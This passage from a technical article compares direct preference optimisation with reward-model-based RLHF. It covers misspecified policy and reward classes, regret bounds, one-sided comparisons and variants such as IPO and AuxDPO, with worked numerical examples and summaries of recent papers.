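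where $w_i$ is the winner and $l_i$ the loser. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with $r_\pi$, the implied reward of the policy, as the candidate. DPO is therefore maximum likelihood over the rewards that the policy class can express.

In the example with 70 wins in 100, the implied reward difference is 0.85 for any $\beta$ and any starting policy, but the resulting policy depends on both.

| Starting probability of the winner | $\beta$ | Probability after DPO |
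|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% |
| 20% | 1 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 58% |

In the third row, the policy still usually gives the response that people like less. This is optimal because, with $\beta=1$, a reward difference of 0.85 is too small to justify moving further from the starting policy.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the policy class is unrestricted, every reward equals some implied reward up to a function of the prompt. Restricting the policy class also restricts the rewards. For log-linear policies, $\pi_\theta(a\mid x) \propto e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,a)}$ with $\pi_0 = \pi_{\theta_0}$, the implied rewards are, up to a function of the prompt, linear in the policy's features $\psi$ with weights $\beta(\theta-\theta_0)$, so DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences.

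### When the two routes agree

If the reward class consists of exactly the implied rewards of the policy class, both routes minimise the same loss over the same set, so the fitted reward is $r_{\hat\pi}$, where $\hat\pi$ is the DPO policy. By the identity above, the reinforcement learning stage minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$ and returns $\hat\pi$. This holds for any dataset, even if the true reward is outside the class, in which case both routes make the same mistake. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version with an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. They prove another with a reference policy, under the added assumption that the best unrestricted DPO policy lies in the class.

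Practice often differs from this case. OpenAI, for instance, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the routes with unlimited data and exact optimisation, judging each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
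|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not | Reward model first at least as good | Either can win; equal if the classes match |

The off-diagonal entries follow from the definitions. If the reward model recovers the true reward, the second stage can find the best policy available, whereas DPO finds the implied reward that best predicts the comparisons, which may not give the best policy. If the policy class contains the best policy, its implied rewards include the true one, and a reward model from a poorer class can only lose information. Shi and colleagues also study online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy. When only the policy class is too small, they give a case where online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme meant to approximate the true objective. When both classes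 are wrong and match each other, online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and the two-stage method.

### A policy class that cannot express the reward

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of the lower-left case. Three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and starts from $\theta=0$. Its implied rewards are multiples of $(1,-1,0)$, plus a constant, so none of them matches the true rewards. The limit of DPO therefore depends on the mix of comparisons, as with any misspecified reward class. The table gives this limit for $\beta = 1$.

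| Comparisons | $\theta$ | Probability of $a_1$ | Probability of $a_2$ (best) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% $a_1$–$a_3$, 5% each other pair | 0.60 | 54% | 16% | 0.87 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% $a_1$–$a_2$, 5% each other pair | −0.49 | 19% | 50% | 1.20 |
| Reward model first, any of these mixes | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 1.42 |

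In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse, even with unlimited data, a correct choice model and a starting policy that covers every response. A reward model that can give each response any score recovers the true rewards from any of the mixes, and the second stage then picks the best $\theta$.

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds a free offset $\delta(x,a)$ to each implied reward. To stop the offsets from absorbing everything, it allows only those that would not change the best policy to first order:

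$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,a\sim\pi_0}\big[\delta(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(a\mid x)\big] = 0 .$$

In the example, this means equal offsets for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The true reward splits into $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ plus the offset $(\tfrac32,\tfrac32,0)$, so AuxDPO gives $\theta = -0.5/\beta$ for every mix. This value is accurate for large $\beta$, where the theory applies, but at $\beta=1$ its magnitude is only half what it should be.

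The experiments used three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. In one setting, the models were trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset. In the other, they were trained on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO's gain over the starting model was larger than DPO's in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and setting. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model generated correct answers to MMLU-Pro questions. IPO and DPOP are variants of DPO.

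| Training data | Starting model | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

These are large improvements, but it is unclear whether the theory explains them. With $n$ comparisons there are $2n$ offsets, and the constraint imposes one equation per trainable weight. Gopalan and colleagues note that weights usually far outnumber comparisons, so the only exact solution is generally $\delta=0$, which is plain DPO. For large models they replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch and keep the offsets away from zero, but their theorem does not cover that version. The comparison also leaves out two-stage RLHF, whose solution AuxDPO is meant to reach. However, the advantage over DPO was pronounced when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which fits the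 theory because training fewer weights makes the policy class smaller.

### Dimension, sample size and the penalty

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound the regret of both routes for finite samples. They assume a true reward that is linear in $d_R$ features, log-linear policies with $d_P$ features, exact optimisation, and policy features rich enough to express every linear reward. Leaving out coverage and logarithmic factors, the bounds are of order

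$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ with a reward model}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ with DPO}.$$

Each route also loses reward to the penalty, at most $\beta$ times the divergence of the unpenalised best policy from the starting policy. With 100 features of each kind and 10,000 comparisons, the expressions are 0.1 and $0.01/\beta$. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO does better when data are plentiful, and a reward model when $n$ is smaller than the dimension.

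This conclusion can't be right when the two feature sets are the same, because both routes then produce the same policy, and so the same regret, apart from the effect of any norm bounds. The regret bounds differ because the DPO proof uses the fact that regret under a KL penalty is quadratic in the reward error. The reward-model proof doesn't use this fact, although it applies there too.

DPO's bound grows like $1/\beta$, so $\beta$ cannot be very small. Nika and colleagues choose $\beta \approx \sqrt{d_P/n}$, where $d_P$ is the number of policy features, which gives a bound of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the policy needs 16 times as many features as the reward, the bound is four times as large as it would be if both needed the same number. They expect such differences mainly in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

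Shi and colleagues find a similar gap without any misspecification. If only $k$ of $d$ reward features matter, a reward model restricted to $k$ nonzero weights has an error of order $k\log d/n$, whereas DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ in their construction. For $k=10$ and $d=10{,}000$, the second rate is about 109 times the first, ignoring constants. But searching over all sets of $k$ features is impractical, and the usual convex substitute has the slower guarantee $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With these values, that guarantee is smaller than $d/n$ only when $n$, the number of comparisons, is below about a million.

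Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that is not linear. If the best linear fit is off by at most $\epsilon$, the reward-model bound gains a constant $2\epsilon$. The DPO bound gains the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a term of order

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best penalised policy and $\pi_{\theta^*}$ its best log-linear approximation. They argue that shrinking $\beta$ like $1/\sqrt n$ removes this term if the divergence stays bounded. But by the identity at the start of this section, the expression is exactly the penalised regret of $\pi_{\theta^*}$, and it need not vanish. Take the earlier case of A, B and C with rewards 0, 1 and −2 and a single feature equal to 2, 1 and 0. No policy proportional to $e^{\theta\phi}$ has an expected reward above 0.10, while always choosing B earns 1. The regret is at least 0.90 for every $\beta$,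 so the divergence must grow like $1/\beta$.

### Same architecture, different results

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the routes agree when the classes nearly match. They fine-tuned Pythia language models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same network, were trained on the same human comparisons and differed only in the last layer. For the reward-model route, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the top and bottom ones, so both routes used the same optimiser.

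With GPT-4o as judge, the reward-model route had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as the amount of preference data varied. A round of this training also improved policies already trained with DPO, without new human data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier.

Their explanation is that the reward is simpler than the policy. A reward model scores a finished summary, but a policy has to account, at every word, for how well the possible continuations will turn out. If training favours simple functions, the fitted reward will be simple, and the second stage searches only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood restricted to those policies gives the same result as the two-stage method, provided the policy class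 can represent the optimum exactly and the optimum's implied reward is also simple. In effect, two classes that are equivalent in theory can differ in which members training tends to find.

The hypothesis predicts no gap when the policy is as simple as the reward. The reward-model route gained only about 1 point on two-word summaries, and nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A reward model can compute ROUGE-L only if it knows the reference. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, and a reward model that cannot learn the references would give poor guidance however complex the policy is.

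### Pairs with only one answer

If $a$ beats $b$ in every comparison, the separation problem drives the DPO policy's probability for $b$ to zero for every positive $\beta$. The loss also does not determine where that probability goes. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal probability, $\beta=0.1$, and nobody has compared $c$ with anything. A policy that gives $a$ 1%, $c$ 99% and $b$ a probability of $10^{-24}$ predicts that $a$ beats $b$ 99.4% of the time. It has almost the lowest possible loss, although there is no evidence in favour of $c$.

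With a separate reward model, developers can bound the scores independently of $\beta$. If no two rewards differ by more than 3 and $\beta=1$, the penalised policy still gives $b$ at least a twentieth of the probability of $a$. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead changes the DPO loss. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give, it minimises $(r_\pi(w)-r_\pi(l)-1)^2$, so a pair with one label has a finite target difference of 1. If one response wins a fraction $p$ of its comparisons with another, the loss is smallest when their rewards differ by $2p-1$, which is 0.4 at a 70% win rate. IPO thus amounts to least squares with a linear link function. Its estimates are not on the Bradley–Terry scale, and it still doesn't determine the probability of $c$.

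*Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025) starts from a different assumption, that an ideal language model $\pi^*$ generates the preferences:

$$P(a\succ b\mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)^\alpha}{\pi^*(a\mid x)^\alpha+\pi^*(b\mid x)^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha>0 .$$

The reward is then $\alpha\log\pi^*$, and the aim is to recover $\pi^*$ itself instead of maximising a reward. The paper proposes three objectives:

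- **Preference maximum likelihood** fits $\pi$ to the comparisons under this formula and adds an explicit penalty $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$.
- **Preference distillation** fits a reward model first, then trains $\pi$ to reproduce its predicted win rates instead of the original yes-or-no labels.
- **Reverse KL** maximises the fitted reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, again with a KL penalty.

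The explicit penalty in the first objective keeps the winner's probability below 100% for the one-sided pair. With two responses, a uniform $\pi_0$ and $\alpha=1$, that probability is 78% at $\beta=1$ and 99.995% at $\beta=0.1$. The penalty also distinguishes between policies that DPO treats as equal. The policy that puts 99% on $c$ has a divergence of 1.04, compared with 0.41 for an even split between $a$ and $c$. Distillation depends on the reward model giving finite rewards. With the Firth estimate for ten wins in ten, the soft label is 95.5%, and at $\alpha=1$ the policy gives the winner odds of 21 to 1. In the third objective, the entropy term keeps the policy spread out even without the KL penalty.

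For a finite policy class that contains $\pi^*$, the paper proves that the divergence between $\pi^*$ and the estimate shrinks like $1/n$ for each objective. The proofs omit the KL penalty and assume that log-probabilities stay within a fixed range, which rules out deterministic preferences. The preference model also favours shorter answers. If each token has probability one half on average, a 100-token answer would beat a 200-token one 97% of the time at $\alpha=0.05$, regardless of quality. DPO's division by $\pi_0$ removes most of this effect. In the paper's experiments on summarisation and chat, the new objectives, especially distillation, matched or beat RLHF and DPO.

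DPO is appealing in practice because it needs no reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as reinforcement learning on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. However, it gives weaker control over responses absent from the data. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a result by Song and colleagues that DPO needs comparisons that cover every policy in the class, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs them to cover only the best one. A hybrid method adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which requires sampling but no reward model. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that this narrows but does not close the gap with the two-stage route.
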